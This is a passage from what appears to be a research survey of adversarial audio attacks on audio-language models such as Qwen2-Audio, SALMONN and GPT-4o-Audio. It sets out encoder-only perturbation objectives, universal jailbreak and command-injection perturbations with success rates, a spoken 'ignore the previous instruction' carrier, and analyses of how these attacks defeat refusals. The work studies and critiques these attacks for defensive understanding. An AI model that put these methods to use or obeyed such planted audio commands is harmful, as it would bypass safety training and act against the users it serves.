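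Attacks on text models give another reason to doubt that discrete tokens protect a model. Text tokens are also discrete, and attackers have long broken refusals by optimizing strings of them. JAMA's 16-token suffix, which broke most of Qwen2-Audio's refusals, carries at most 275 bits if each token is one choice among about 150,000. GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer can carry that many bits in 1.6 seconds of audio. The comparison is loose because some token sequences can't be produced from any waveform, but it suggests that today's tokenizers let through more than enough information for an attack.

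A much smaller codebook might offer real protection, and SpeechGPT is weak evidence that it does. But a smaller codebook would also discard more of the information that makes speech input useful. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) compared the two kinds of input on the same language models and found that continuous features did better on most tasks, though not on phoneme recognition. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the WavLM-Large encoder, emotion recognition accuracy was 66% with continuous features and 36% with tokens.

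## Attacks computed on the audio encoder alone

T-SemAttack changed speech features without running the language model that receives them. An attack of this kind needs only the encoder's weights, and it takes less computation because gradients don't have to pass through a language model with billions of parameters. It could also apply to more systems, since a company may keep its language model secret but build on a public encoder, which attackers could use to compute perturbations.

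### Which encoders the models use

Many audio-language models build on Whisper's encoder. Qwen2-Audio uses the Whisper-large-v3 version, and Qwen-Audio and LLaMA-Omni also use Whisper encoders. SALMONN combines Whisper's encoder with BEATs, an encoder for general sounds, and WavLLM combines it with WavLM, another speech encoder. These models replace Whisper's decoder with a language model, so an attack on the decoder's end-of-text token, like the one in *Muting Whisper*, doesn't necessarily work on them.

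Other developers use different encoders. VideoLLaMA2, a model that takes video and sound, has a BEATs encoder. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes Gemma 4's encoder as a separate design with about 305 million parameters.

Two models that list Whisper as their encoder may have different encoder weights. Some developers freeze the encoder and train only the parts after it, which works well for English speech recognition, while others continue to train it. Chu and colleagues initialized Qwen2-Audio's encoder from Whisper-large-v3 but kept its weights trainable, so it is probably no longer identical to the public version. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) call the encoders of Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni "Whisper-style", which describes their design but not the origin of their weights.

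### Pushing features away or pulling them towards a target

Write f(x) for the encoder's output on recording x, and f(x)ₜ for the vector it produces for time slice t. An untargeted attack pushes the features away from their original values:

maximize ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

Other attacks, including T-SemAttack, instead minimize the cosine similarity between the two outputs. Neither approach lets the attacker choose what the model recognizes in place of the original speech.

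A targeted attack starts from a second recording u, which contains the words the attacker wants the model to hear. It pulls the features of the carrier towards those of u:

minimize (1/T) Σₜ [ 1 − cos( f(x + δ)ₜ , f(u)ₜ ) ] subject to the same limit,

where T is the number of slices.

Even a perfect targeted attack only makes the model respond as if someone had spoken u. Unlike the attacks in earlier sections, it doesn't let the attacker choose the model's answer. If the language model would refuse u when a person says it aloud, it should refuse it here too.

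*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes an early targeted attack on ImageBind, the encoder in PandaGPT. The attack changed a clip's spectrogram until its encoding was closer to a chosen target than the encodings of clips that matched the target. With changes of 0.05 or more, almost every altered clip fooled retrieval and classification systems built on ImageBind. The attack had to match only one vector per clip, whereas a targeted attack on Qwen2-Audio's encoder has to match 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, in order.

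### Whisper under optimized noise

Whisper copes well with ordinary background noise, but *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) provided the first evidence that this robustness doesn't protect it from optimized noise. Olivier and Raj used projected gradient descent to make Whisper mistranscribe 75 recordings of read speech. For comparison, they also attacked a model from the SpeechBrain toolkit that was trained on far less data, and they tested every model with random white noise as loud as the speech. The table gives word error rates, which can exceed 100% when a model adds words.

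| Model | Clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | Optimized noise, 40 dB | Optimized noise, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain (165 million parameters) | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny (39 million) | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small (244 million) | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large (1,550 million) | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

At 40 dB, the optimized noise has one ten-thousandth of the power of the white noise, yet it did slightly more damage to Whisper large. Whisper small handled white noise much better than the SpeechBrain model but did no better against optimized noise. Whisper's training on a huge variety of recordings seems to have helped with average noise but not with the worst case.

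Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe a fixed command to open a website. The standard attack had trouble with the first token of the command, so they doubled that token's weight in the loss. The modified attack succeeded on between 53% and 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. On the large model it succeeded on 82%, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 dB. (The paper says that only results above 30 dB count as successes, which doesn't fit this average.)

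A third attack made multilingual Whisper misidentify the spoken language. A single perturbation, added to every recording at almost 40 dB, raised the medium model's word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points.

All these attacks used gradients from the whole of Whisper, including the decoder. They show that the complete recognizer is fragile, but not how much of the weakness lies in the encoder, the part that audio-language models reuse.

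### Making Qwen2-Audio mishear

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* includes a more direct test, separate from the forced commands covered earlier. Sadasivan and colleagues attacked only Qwen2-Audio's encoder, using the untargeted objective. The encoder outputs 960,000 numbers, and an optimizer can increase the total distance by changing a few of them a lot. To spread the change, the researchers ignored a random half of the numbers at each step.

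They optimized the noise on 100 four-second clips of read speech and evaluated it on 2,000 clips, with a written request for a transcript. They measured perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the words it produces. Perplexity on clean speech averaged 1.16, or a typical token probability of about 0.86. They set a threshold that only 1% of clean outputs exceeded. The last column compares each transcript with the model's own transcript of the clean clip.

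| Noise added | Above 99th percentile | Above 95th percentile | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ε = 0.01 | 5.65% | 12.35% | 0.21 |
| Optimized, ε = 0.01 | 15.45% | 32.95% | 0.28 |
| Random, ε = 0.1 | 17.15% | 30.95% | 0.21 |
| Optimized, ε = 0.1 | 62.75% | 70.15% | 0.55 |

At ε = 0.1, 62.75% of outputs passed the threshold with optimized noise and 17.15% with random noise. The optimized noise could have been up to three times as powerful, because uniform random noise within a given limit has a third of the power of noise that always sits at the limit. But that difference can't explain much of the gap, since raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 made the random noise a hundred times as powerful and added less than 12 points.

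The effect at the lower amplitude is less clear. Optimized noise made the model noticeably less certain, but the word error rate rose only from 0.21 to 0.28. The error rates also count harmless differences in format. In one printed example, the model put a label before its transcript of the clean clip and left it out when random noise was present. It transcribed the word correctly both times, but the missing label counts as an error.

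### One perturbation that imitates a chosen sentence

In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper applied the targeted objective to the same model. Their targets were synthetic speech recordings of the wake phrase from Sadasivan and colleagues' study, an order to unlock a door, and a threat to delete data. They computed the encoder's features for each target once, then searched for a single perturbation that would move any carrier's features towards the target's.

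Their loss compares the features slice by slice. A single cosine over the whole sequence would let slices with long vectors hide errors in slices with short ones. Suppose the target has two slices, with vectors of length 10 and 1, and the attack matches the long vector perfectly but reverses the short one. The overall cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, which looks nearly perfect. The slice-by-slice loss is 1, halfway between its best and worst values, so the optimizer keeps adjusting the short vector.

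The researchers averaged this loss over recordings from a 100-hour collection of audiobooks, limited every sample of the perturbation to 0.02, and ran 30,000 steps. They then added each perturbation to 1,000 recordings from each of three other sets. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's transcript matched the target exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. For the wake phrase, they also accepted common misspellings of the name.

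| Target | Telephone calls | Audiobooks | One-second commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Order to unlock a door | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| Threat to delete data | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same limit never produced a target in five separate draws. Ziv and colleagues suggest that the wake phrase did worst partly because the one-second clips leave so little time. But it also had the lowest success rate on the longer recordings, and the threat, which has more words, worked best on the one-second clips. The wake phrase may have done worst because its unusual name is hard to get transcribed as intended.

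Without the language model, a thousand attack steps took about two minutes, compared with seven and a half through the whole model, and needed half the memory. At the faster speed, a full run takes about an hour. The comparison covers only speed and memory, so it doesn't show whether the faster attack is less successful.

Each perturbation works across speakers and recordings, but every target sentence needs its own. The researchers tested only Qwen2-Audio. They also measured success by transcripts, so the results don't show what the model would do if the user had asked it to summarize the recording or answer a question. They conclude that safety measures in or after the language model are insufficient against this attack. That goes further than the experiment, which includes no request the model would normally refuse. The experiment does show that a filter on the user's real words would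 miss the command, because the user never spoke it.

### Models that also take video

Hussain and colleagues tested whether changing only the sound can mislead a model that also receives video. They asked VideoLLaMA2 multiple-choice questions about videos, and many of the questions required both sound and picture. The attack added the same ten-second perturbation to the audio of every clip, repeating it as needed, and left the video unchanged. They counted the attack as successful when it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

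Hussain and colleagues compared six objectives, each trained for 150 passes through the data. Pushing the encoder's features away from the clean ones changed 89.1% of correct answers. The output-based attack, which makes the correct answer less likely and requires gradients through the whole model, changed only 10.3%. All six objectives together reached 96.0%. They conclude that the encoder is a critical weak point. However, in another of their experiments the output-based attack exceeded 80% when it ran for many more steps, which suggests that the encoder objective may mainly be faster to optimize.

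These perturbations were also loud. The encoder attack had a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.77 dB, so the perturbation had about one and a half times the power of the original sound. The paper calls the distortion low, mainly on the basis of LPIPS, a measure of image similarity applied to spectrograms. The encoder attack succeeded 49% of the time with a limit of 0.3 per sample, fifteen times the limit used by Ziv and colleagues.

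Loudness probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the perturbation that changed 89% of answers on general videos changed only 13% on videos of musical performances. A perturbation trained on music videos instead succeeded on 89% of music questions and 2% of general ones. This specificity limits the attack, because the attacker would have to know what kind of sound the victim's clip contains.

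Hussain and colleagues tested whether the attack carries over to other encoders by measuring the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, where 1 means the same direction. They included PANNs, a set of sound-classification networks that they used only for measurement.

| Encoder measured | Attack made on VideoLLaMA2 | Attack made on Qwen2.5-Omni | Attack made on Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
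| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PANNs | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The paper's text takes some figures for the VideoLLaMA2 attack from a row and another from a column, but only the layout above fits PANNs, which has a row and no column. In that layout, the VideoLLaMA2 attack affected its own encoder most, as the researchers say. The Qwen attacks did not. The features of Qwen3-Omni's encoder hardly moved under any attack, including the one made on it, and those of Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder moved about equally under all three. Because the Qwen3-Omni attack barely worked on its own encoder, it provides little evidence about transfer to others.

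### What a shared encoder would mean

A shared encoder could expose two models to the same attack. If their encoders are identical and a perturbation exactly reproduces the features of a spoken command, both language models receive the same input they would receive from the real command, regardless of their size or safety training.

In practice the match is only approximate. Ziv and colleagues' loss compares the direction of the vectors but not their length, and two adapters may respond differently to the remaining error. A model with a second encoder, such as SALMONN, also receives features that the attack was not optimized to match.

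None of the encoder-only studies tested a perturbation on two audio-language models with the same encoder. In the closest test, Chen, Wang and colleagues optimized recordings through the whole of Voxtral-Mini, then tested them on Voxtral-Small, which has the same encoder and a larger language model. Success rates ranged from 14% to 65%, but the result can't be credited to the encoder alone because the optimization used the full model.

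Speech recognizers provide more evidence, although it concerns related rather than identical encoders. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, altered WavLM features instead of the waveform. An optimizer adjusted the features over 50 steps until Whisper-small mistranscribed the speech that a vocoder produced from them. The total change could be at most 10% of the features' original size. Whisper-small's word error rate rose from 4.8% to 75.4%. With the vocoder but no attack objective, the rate was 6.6%, so resynthesis alone did little harm.

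The same recordings gave Whisper-large a word error rate of 53.0%. Whisper-small and Whisper-large share a design and much of their training data, but OpenAI trained them separately, so their weights differ. The attack also transferred to HuBERT (39.8%) and wav2vec 2.0 (42.1%), which have different encoders. Searching in WavLM's features may have helped with this transfer, since WavLM's training resembles HuBERT's. As in Olivier and Raj's study, the gradients came from the whole of Whisper-small, and Liao and colleagues tested only transcription.

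Attacks prepared without access to Whisper can fail almost completely to transfer to it. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that four such attacks raised Whisper-small's word error rate by about half a percentage point or less on average. The attacks altered only a three-second window, and Whisper's encoder can use the clean speech on both sides of it.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) provides the closest evidence on retrained encoders. The researchers used three recognizers built from the same pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network, with the whole network trained further on 1, 10 or 960 hours of transcribed speech. They altered audio to make one recognizer transcribe a chosen sentence, then measured how much of that sentence appeared in another's transcript of the same audio. Among the three, 43% to 81% of the characters matched. Among recognizers trained from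 scratch, the match was about 15% to 20%, the same as for two unrelated sentences.

Some of the attack therefore survived retraining, so a perturbation computed on public Whisper weights could plausibly affect a model like Qwen2-Audio, whose developers kept training the encoder. But a partly correct sentence may not work as a command. Olivier and colleagues also attribute the transfer to self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns to predict hidden parts of its input, whereas Whisper learned from transcripts. A direct test would be to compute one perturbation on the public Whisper-large-v3 encoder and try it on several audio-language models, some with frozen encoders and some with retrained ones.

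## Measurements of what the perturbation does inside the model

A targeted encoder attack works because the model reacts as if someone had spoken the target sentence. It is less clear why attacks that optimize the model's output work, because the optimizer can use any features that make the target text likely. The main possible explanations are that the perturbation adds speech that only the model recognizes, that it draws attention away from the user's instruction, and that it changes features that mean nothing to a listener.

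Much of the evidence is correlational, meaning that researchers record something inside the model and find that it accompanies successful attacks. In a causal test, researchers change one thing, such as part of the perturbation or an activation (an internal value of the network), and check whether the attack still works.

### Hostile words in the transcript

SALMONN is convenient for this kind of study because its two encoders come from networks with readable outputs: Whisper, which transcribes speech, and BEATs, which labels sounds. Gupta and colleagues logged both outputs while optimizing recordings to make SALMONN produce derogatory sentences.

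After 10 rounds, the transcript of the boy's question about the highest mountain had "hardest" instead of "highest". After 500 rounds it read "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world." The song's transcript began as two words of its lyrics and after 100 rounds had become a first-person statement by a self-declared bigot. Listeners can't make out any such sentence in the noise. The attack's success sometimes jumped when the transcript became especially unpleasant, and "speech" began to appear among the top sound labels. Gupta and colleagues infer that the perturbation encodes hostile speech, which gives the model a hostile persona to continue.

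Some details of the logs fit this poorly. For the song, "speech" is among the three printed labels only after 1,000 rounds, when the transcript had become a harmless phrase about thinking. Yet 1,000 rounds was the most effective length of optimization for that recording. Whisper also writes words when there is nothing to hear, and in the run that started from silence, the transcript stayed at "you" throughout. SALMONN's language model receives the encoders' features, not the transcript, so the transcript is only one possible reading of those features.

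The attack can work without hostile speech in the transcript. In the quiet attacks, where the perturbation was tightly limited, the transcripts and sound labels stayed the same as before optimization, yet 7% to 40% of prompts still succeeded. The bottom of that range is no better than the 8% for random noise, but the top is five times as high. Hostile speech may still contribute when the limits are looser. A filter applied to transcripts would also miss these quiet recordings, because their transcripts contain only an innocent question about a mountain.

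GRM, the universal attack on selected frequency bands by Wang, Na and colleagues, provides similar evidence on a different model, Qwen2-Audio. Their perturbation succeeded on 92% of harmful requests. When they added it to audiobook recordings and asked the same model for a transcript, the word error rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%. If the perturbation contained a sentence that the model recognized as speech, one would expect more of it to appear in the transcripts.

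### Attention to the altered audio

For each token a language model writes, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the preceding tokens. Chen, Wang and colleagues used these weights to study why AudioHijack, their prompt-injection attack, sometimes failed with new instructions. The altered audio received more attention in successful attempts than in failed ones, where attention shifted to the user's instruction and the rest of the context.

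They turned this observation into a term in the loss. Let Q be the tokens of the target response, K the tokens of the altered audio, and W the attention weight from token q to token k in one head of one layer. The audio's average share over all L layers and H heads is

A = (1/LH) Σ_layers Σ_heads (1/|Q|) Σ_{q in Q} Σ_{k in K} W_{q,k}

and the extra term is

L_att = max(κ − A, 0), with κ = 0.015.

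The attack multiplies this term by 50 and adds it to the rest of the loss. If the audio receives 1% of the attention, the term adds 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 to the loss. Once the share reaches 1.5%, the term is zero, and raising the share further does not reduce it.

The audio's share also rose during optimization without this term, but more slowly. Adding the term improved success on Voxtral-Mini with instructions not used in training, especially after training on only two instructions.

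This ablation is causal evidence that the term helps, but weaker evidence that attention is the mechanism, because the term works by changing the recording, which can change much else in the model. The change in attention could also be partly a result of the attack's success, since a model that is writing a planted sentence needs little information from the user's question. A more direct test would keep the recording the same, force the attention weights back to their normal values while the model runs, and check whether the planted sentence disappears.

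### Which frequencies the attack needs

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited AdvWave-P, a version of AdvWave that changes the whole recording instead of appending a clip. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, it raised the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 0.8% to 76.7% across 520 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then deleted one frequency band at a time from each finished perturbation, leaving the speech untouched.

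| Band deleted | Share of the perturbation's energy | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 11% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 15% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 15% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24% | 5% |

The bands' apparent importance closely follows their energy (a rank correlation of 0.95), and the highest band ranks first on both. When Chen, Kim and colleagues redrew the bands to hold equal energy, deleting any one of them left a success rate of 7% to 16%. With 16 narrower bands, the one from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz stood out, but the researchers had no matched control at that resolution and leave open whether that band is especially important.

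Lost energy alone does not explain the damage from deleting a frequency band. Turning down the whole perturbation to remove the same amount of energy left the attack's success rate at 75% to 79%. But this is a gentler change, since deleting the highest band changes the perturbation by 49% of its original size, while turning it down to match changes it by only 13%. A fairer control deleted the same amount of energy in scattered pieces. Deleting a continuous band did more damage than this control did, mainly at low frequencies, so the damage also depends on which pieces are deleted together.

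A finished perturbation seems to need nearly all of its frequency bands. No single band worked alone, and in a test on 50 requests, keeping seven of the eight bands gave a success rate of only 28%. But a perturbation can still work if it is optimized from the start on only part of the spectrum. In a pilot on 20 requests, the researchers reran the optimization with about half of the frequencies, chosen at random. Success averaged 86%, compared with 95% for the full spectrum. The optimizer tunes all the available frequencies together, so removing some afterwards damages the solution, but if they are excluded from the start, it can find a different one.

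The band deletions are also awkward for the hidden-speech explanation. People understand telephone speech that contains almost nothing above 3,400 Hz, so a smuggled sentence with an ordinary speech spectrum should survive the loss of everything above 5,600 Hz. The attack mostly didn't. (A sentence that only the model recognizes might of course have a different spectrum.)

### Choosing bands by their gradients

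GRM approaches frequency from the attacker's side, by choosing where to put a new perturbation. Written out, the ratio of gradients that Wang, Na and colleagues compute for each band k of the spectrogram is

score(k) = J(k) / (T(k) + η)

where J(k) is the sum over time of the absolute gradients of the jailbreak loss, T(k) is the same sum for Whisper's transcription loss, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

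They compared several choices of bands on Qwen2-Audio, using 104 test requests:

| Bands changed | Success rate | Word error rate on ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| 48 with the highest scores | 92.3% | 3.6% |
| 48 at random | 82.7% | 4.1% |
| All 128 | 78.9% | 13.7% |
| Random noise, no optimization | 21.2% | 3.3% |

The attack succeeded on about ten more requests with selected bands than with random ones. Using all 128 bands did worst among the optimized versions. An imperfect search, as with WhisperInject's larger budgets, or overfitting to the training requests is a likelier reason than the extra bands being useless. Wang, Na and colleagues suggest that changing too many bands makes the model's answers drift from the request. This sometimes happened even with selected bands. When asked for a script to harvest user data, the model explained how to write a film script.

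The best bands differed between models, although the paper describes all four as using the same Whisper encoder. Selective attacks worked poorly on Qwen2.5-Omni, where changing 96 of the 128 bands succeeded on 26% of requests, compared with 87.5% for changing all of them. On LLaMA-Omni2, scoring the bands with a different version of Whisper selected a set that overlapped the original by only 28%, and success fell from 82% to 55%. Band choice therefore matters on some models, but there is no sign that any one frequency range works best for jailbreaking all of them.

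The written prompt in these tests also instructed the model to begin with the agreeing sentence that the perturbation was optimized to produce. The results therefore show the effect of adding the audio to a prompt that already pushes the model towards compliance.

Chen, Kim and colleagues tried GRM's selection rule on AdvWave-P with 20 requests. The rule reached 75%, while random selections of the same width reached 75% to 95%. The researchers call this result inconclusive, and the experiment didn't test whether the rule spares transcription, which is the purpose of GRM.

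### Which layers carry the attack

The audit also measured how far deleting each band moved Qwen2-Audio's average activation over the audio tokens at every layer. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict from this distance whether a deletion breaks the attack, adjusting for the request and the band's energy. The coefficient for the distance rose from 0.63 where the audio enters the language model to 0.93 at layer 30 of 32, an increase of 0.29 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.51).

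So changes in late layers correlate more closely with the attack's failure, but this doesn't show that late layers cause it. To test causation, Chen, Kim and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took recordings that had lost a band and, at one layer at a time, restored the audio activations from the full attack. Restoring them at the language model's input brought back 83% of the jailbreaks, compared with 33% at layer 12 and none from layer 18 on.

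By the middle of the network, the tokens after the audio have already used the damaged audio in earlier layers, and repairing it at one later layer can't undo that. The test therefore doesn't establish that the attack happens in the early layers. A control band also gave a similar pattern, and the test used only 12 recordings, so the researchers report no causal layer.

Djanibekov and colleagues patched activations in the opposite direction, from clean recordings into successful attacks on Qwen2-Audio. They ranked neurons by how much the perturbation changed their activations, then gave the most affected ones their clean values. Doing this in the audio encoder stopped most attacks. In the language model, patching 5% of the activations was enough.

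This is causal evidence that the attack depends on those changes, but it doesn't locate the attack in either component. The perturbation passes through the encoder and then the language model, so blocking it in either place should work. The clean values also come from a request the model normally refuses, and they carry over some of that refusal. A word-matching rule classified answers as safe or unsafe, and it could count a meaningless answer as a successful defence.

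### What happens to the refusal

If the language model produces the refusal, a successful perturbation must eventually affect the part of it that refuses. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) looked for that part using unperturbed harmful speech. At each layer, Foo and Lee computed the average difference between activations for harmful and benign requests, removed the direction of that difference, and measured how much the model still favoured openings such as "I'm" over ones such as "Sure".

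On Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered this refusal score by 7.10, from 6.85 to slightly below zero. Removing the corresponding direction at the connection between the encoder and the language model lowered it by only 0.013. A direction computed from written requests had 99% of the effect of the one computed from speech, which fits the idea that audio models' refusals come from text training. The effect fell to 1.79 when the comparison used more naturally worded benign requests.

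At layer 8, the same direction separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly, yet removing it changed the score by only 0.10. A layer can therefore contain information that the model doesn't rely on there. The score also doesn't fully capture the effect of removing the direction, which turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but changed none of the refusals from DeSTA2.5, another audio-language model, into harmful answers.

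Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied successful audio jailbreaks on six models. Simple classifiers could tell these inputs from benign ones in the middle and late layers, while the probability of refusal words stayed near zero. They conclude that the models detect the risk but don't refuse. The classifiers may partly be picking up the style of the jailbreaks, some of which are dialogues between several speakers. The low refusal probability is also close to guaranteed, because the researchers selected inputs that the models had answered and averaged the probability over the whole answer. Most of these jailbreaks didn't come from gradient-based optimization, so the result may not apply to perturbations.

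Changes in delivery may weaken refusals in a similar way. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that a panicked voice moved Qwen2-Audio's activations away from a refusal direction, from 0.42 for neutral speech to −0.31. The paper presents this explanation as a hypothesis, since unfamiliar-sounding audio or a change in attention could produce the same shift.

### Comparing the explanations

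| Explanation | Correlational evidence | Causal evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled speech | Hostile transcripts and "speech" labels in loud attacks | None | SALMONN |
| Captured attention | More attention to the audio when attacks succeed | Rewarding attention improves success with new instructions | Voxtral-Mini for the ablation |
| Features without audible meaning | Attacks that succeed while transcripts stay correct | Deleting bands or restoring clean activations stops attacks, but doesn't show what the features represent | SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio |

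The explanation that perturbations work through features without audible meaning fits the widest range of results, partly because it predicts so little. It amounts to the claim that the optimizer found a pattern that works, which is compatible with almost any successful attack. The other two explanations, smuggled speech and captured attention, are more specific and so easier to disprove. Smuggled speech has already failed as a general explanation, but no one has yet run a test that could rule out captured attention.

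The explanations are also compatible. A loud perturbation might create hostile speech that then attracts the model's attention, while a quiet one might attract attention through features that don't appear in a transcript. The attacks also had different goals: hateful text on SALMONN, planted sentences on Voxtral-Mini and answers to harmful requests on Qwen2-Audio. Apparent disagreement about the mechanism could therefore come from differences between the models or goals. The audit couldn't check its findings on LLaMA-Omni because that model already answered 41% of the requests without an attack. All of these models take continuous features, so the mechanism in models with discrete audio tokens is even less certain.

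## Transfer between models and trials on commercial voice systems

An attacker targeting a company's private voice model has to prepare the recording on a surrogate model. If perturbations work through features that mean nothing to a listener, the company's model may not have learned the same features. Evidence so far suggests that perturbations often transfer to copies of the surrogate and closely related models, but rarely to an unrelated model that firmly refuses harmful requests.

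### Transfer between open models

Chen, Song and colleagues ran the broadest test, using AUDIOJAILBREAK's single-request attack. They computed perturbations on each of their eight continuous models and tested the recordings on the other seven and on two discrete models, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. They again allowed ten tries per recording and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers.

The table averages each target's results over the surrogates. Its second column gives the number of requests, out of 50, that seem to have remained after the researchers excluded those a model answered without an attack. The paper doesn't state these numbers, so the table uses the smallest ones that fit all but two of its percentages.

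| Target | Requests remaining | Share of trials | At least once in ten | Range across surrogates (at least once in ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 3 | 19% | 67% | 33–100% |
| Qwen-Audio | 8 | 12% | 34% | 13–63% |
| BLSP | 13 | 37% | 37% | 23–54% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 23 | 8% | 23% | 4–48% |
| ICHIGO | 27 | 24% | 24% | 15–37% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 28 | 20% | 20% | 11–29% |
| LLaSM | 39 | 2% | 10% | 3–15% |
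| Mini-Omni | 40 | 15% | 48% | 35–58% |
| SpeechGPT | 44 | 2% | 12% | 9–21% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 50 | 0.5% | 2% | 0–4% |

Much of the variation seems to come from how readily each target refuses. The three models with the fewest remaining requests have average rates of 34% to 67%, while three of the four with the most have rates of 12% or less. The exception is Mini-Omni, whose 48% is largely due to the repeated tries, since only 15% of single trials succeeded.

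Excluding the requests that a model answers without a perturbation removes the most obvious source of inflated rates, but probably not all the inflation. A model that refuses only three requests out of 50 may refuse them so narrowly that almost any disturbance changes the outcome. Even random noise sometimes gets past SALMONN's refusals. The transfer table includes no random-noise control, so nobody can tell how much of SALMONN's 67% (two requests out of three) depends on the perturbation.

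The results on Mini-Omni2 are a clearer sign of real transfer. Perturbations made on its predecessor, Mini-Omni, succeeded against it in 23% of trials, compared with 2% to 12% for those made on other models. But perturbations made on Qwen-Audio never worked on Qwen2-Audio, although the same company developed both models and both use Whisper encoders.

Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio resists transfer because its developers trained it on private data. Its firmer refusals are another possible reason. White-box perturbations, optimized on Qwen2-Audio itself, overcame 90% of its refusals. An effective perturbation therefore exists for most of these requests, but optimizing on another model almost never finds it.

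Wang, Na and colleagues found a similar pattern with GRM, in which one perturbation has to work on many requests. They applied each model's perturbation to three other models, and the success rate fell in most cases. The exception was the perturbation made on Qwen2.5-Omni, which succeeded on 71% of requests with LLaMA-Omni2 and 70% with MERaLiON-2. It also raised those models' word error rates on ordinary speech to 43% and 29%. The researchers think this perturbation's wider range of frequencies may partly explain both the successful transfer and the higher error rates. Some of the jailbreak success may also come from the written prompt, which told the models to begin by agreeing.

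### A trial on GPT-4o-Audio

Chen, Song and colleagues also sent recordings from all eight surrogates to GPT-4o-Audio, a closed model from OpenAI. The success rate for harmful requests was 0%, which they attribute to safety training and to filters on the input and output. In *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark of audio-language models, two versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 98% and 99% of spoken jailbreaks that contained no perturbation. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 31%, so a harmful answer from either Gemini model would be much weaker evidence that a perturbation had transferred.

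In the better-known result, Chen, Song and colleagues tested the weaker attacker, who plays a clip after the user's question. The goal was to make GPT-4o-Audio say a fixed sentence that rudely refuses to answer. Depending on the surrogate, GPT-4o-Audio said it at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions. The paper calls this a jailbreak, but the model only gave a rude reply and no dangerous information.

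It is also unclear how much the perturbation contributed, because the carrier is a synthetic voice saying to ignore the previous instruction and reply with the target sentence, and a model might follow that instruction without any perturbation. In the paper's one example of a control, a user asks how many stars the solar system has. GPT-4o-Audio answered correctly when the unperturbed clip followed the question and gave the rude reply when the perturbed clip did. However, the paper's text gives no success rate for the unperturbed clip, and its discussion of defences mentions that some unperturbed carriers succeeded.

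The success rate excludes prompts that succeed "without attacks". This exclusion deals with most of the problem if "without attacks" means with the unperturbed clip, but it has no effect if the phrase means with the user's question alone, because no ordinary question would produce that sentence.

Ten tries make even a small baseline important. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

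1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A p of 1.4% gives 13%, and a p of 4% gives 34%. Plain spoken instructions can reach such rates on commercial models. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested malicious instructions read aloud by a speech synthesizer, with the user's own instructions given as text. The malicious instructions succeeded 1.3% of the time on GPT-Audio mini and 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus. The GPT-4o-Audio trial used a different model and different instructions, so these figures can't replace its missing control, but they show why it needed one.

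The differences between surrogates don't resolve this either, because with 50 questions, chance alone could produce a spread nearly as wide as 13% to 34%. Playing the unperturbed clip ten times after each question would take only 500 queries and show what the perturbation adds.

### Commercial copies of open models

In the mildest form of transfer, the model stays the same and only its instructions change. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* tests this on Qwen2-Audio by adding a system instruction that tells the model, among other things, to ignore background noise. Noise optimized without this instruction still produced the wake phrase every time. Noise meant only to confuse the model also kept most of its effect. Its average perplexity was 12.0 under the new instruction and 14.1 under the default one, compared with 2.5 and 3.0 for random noise.

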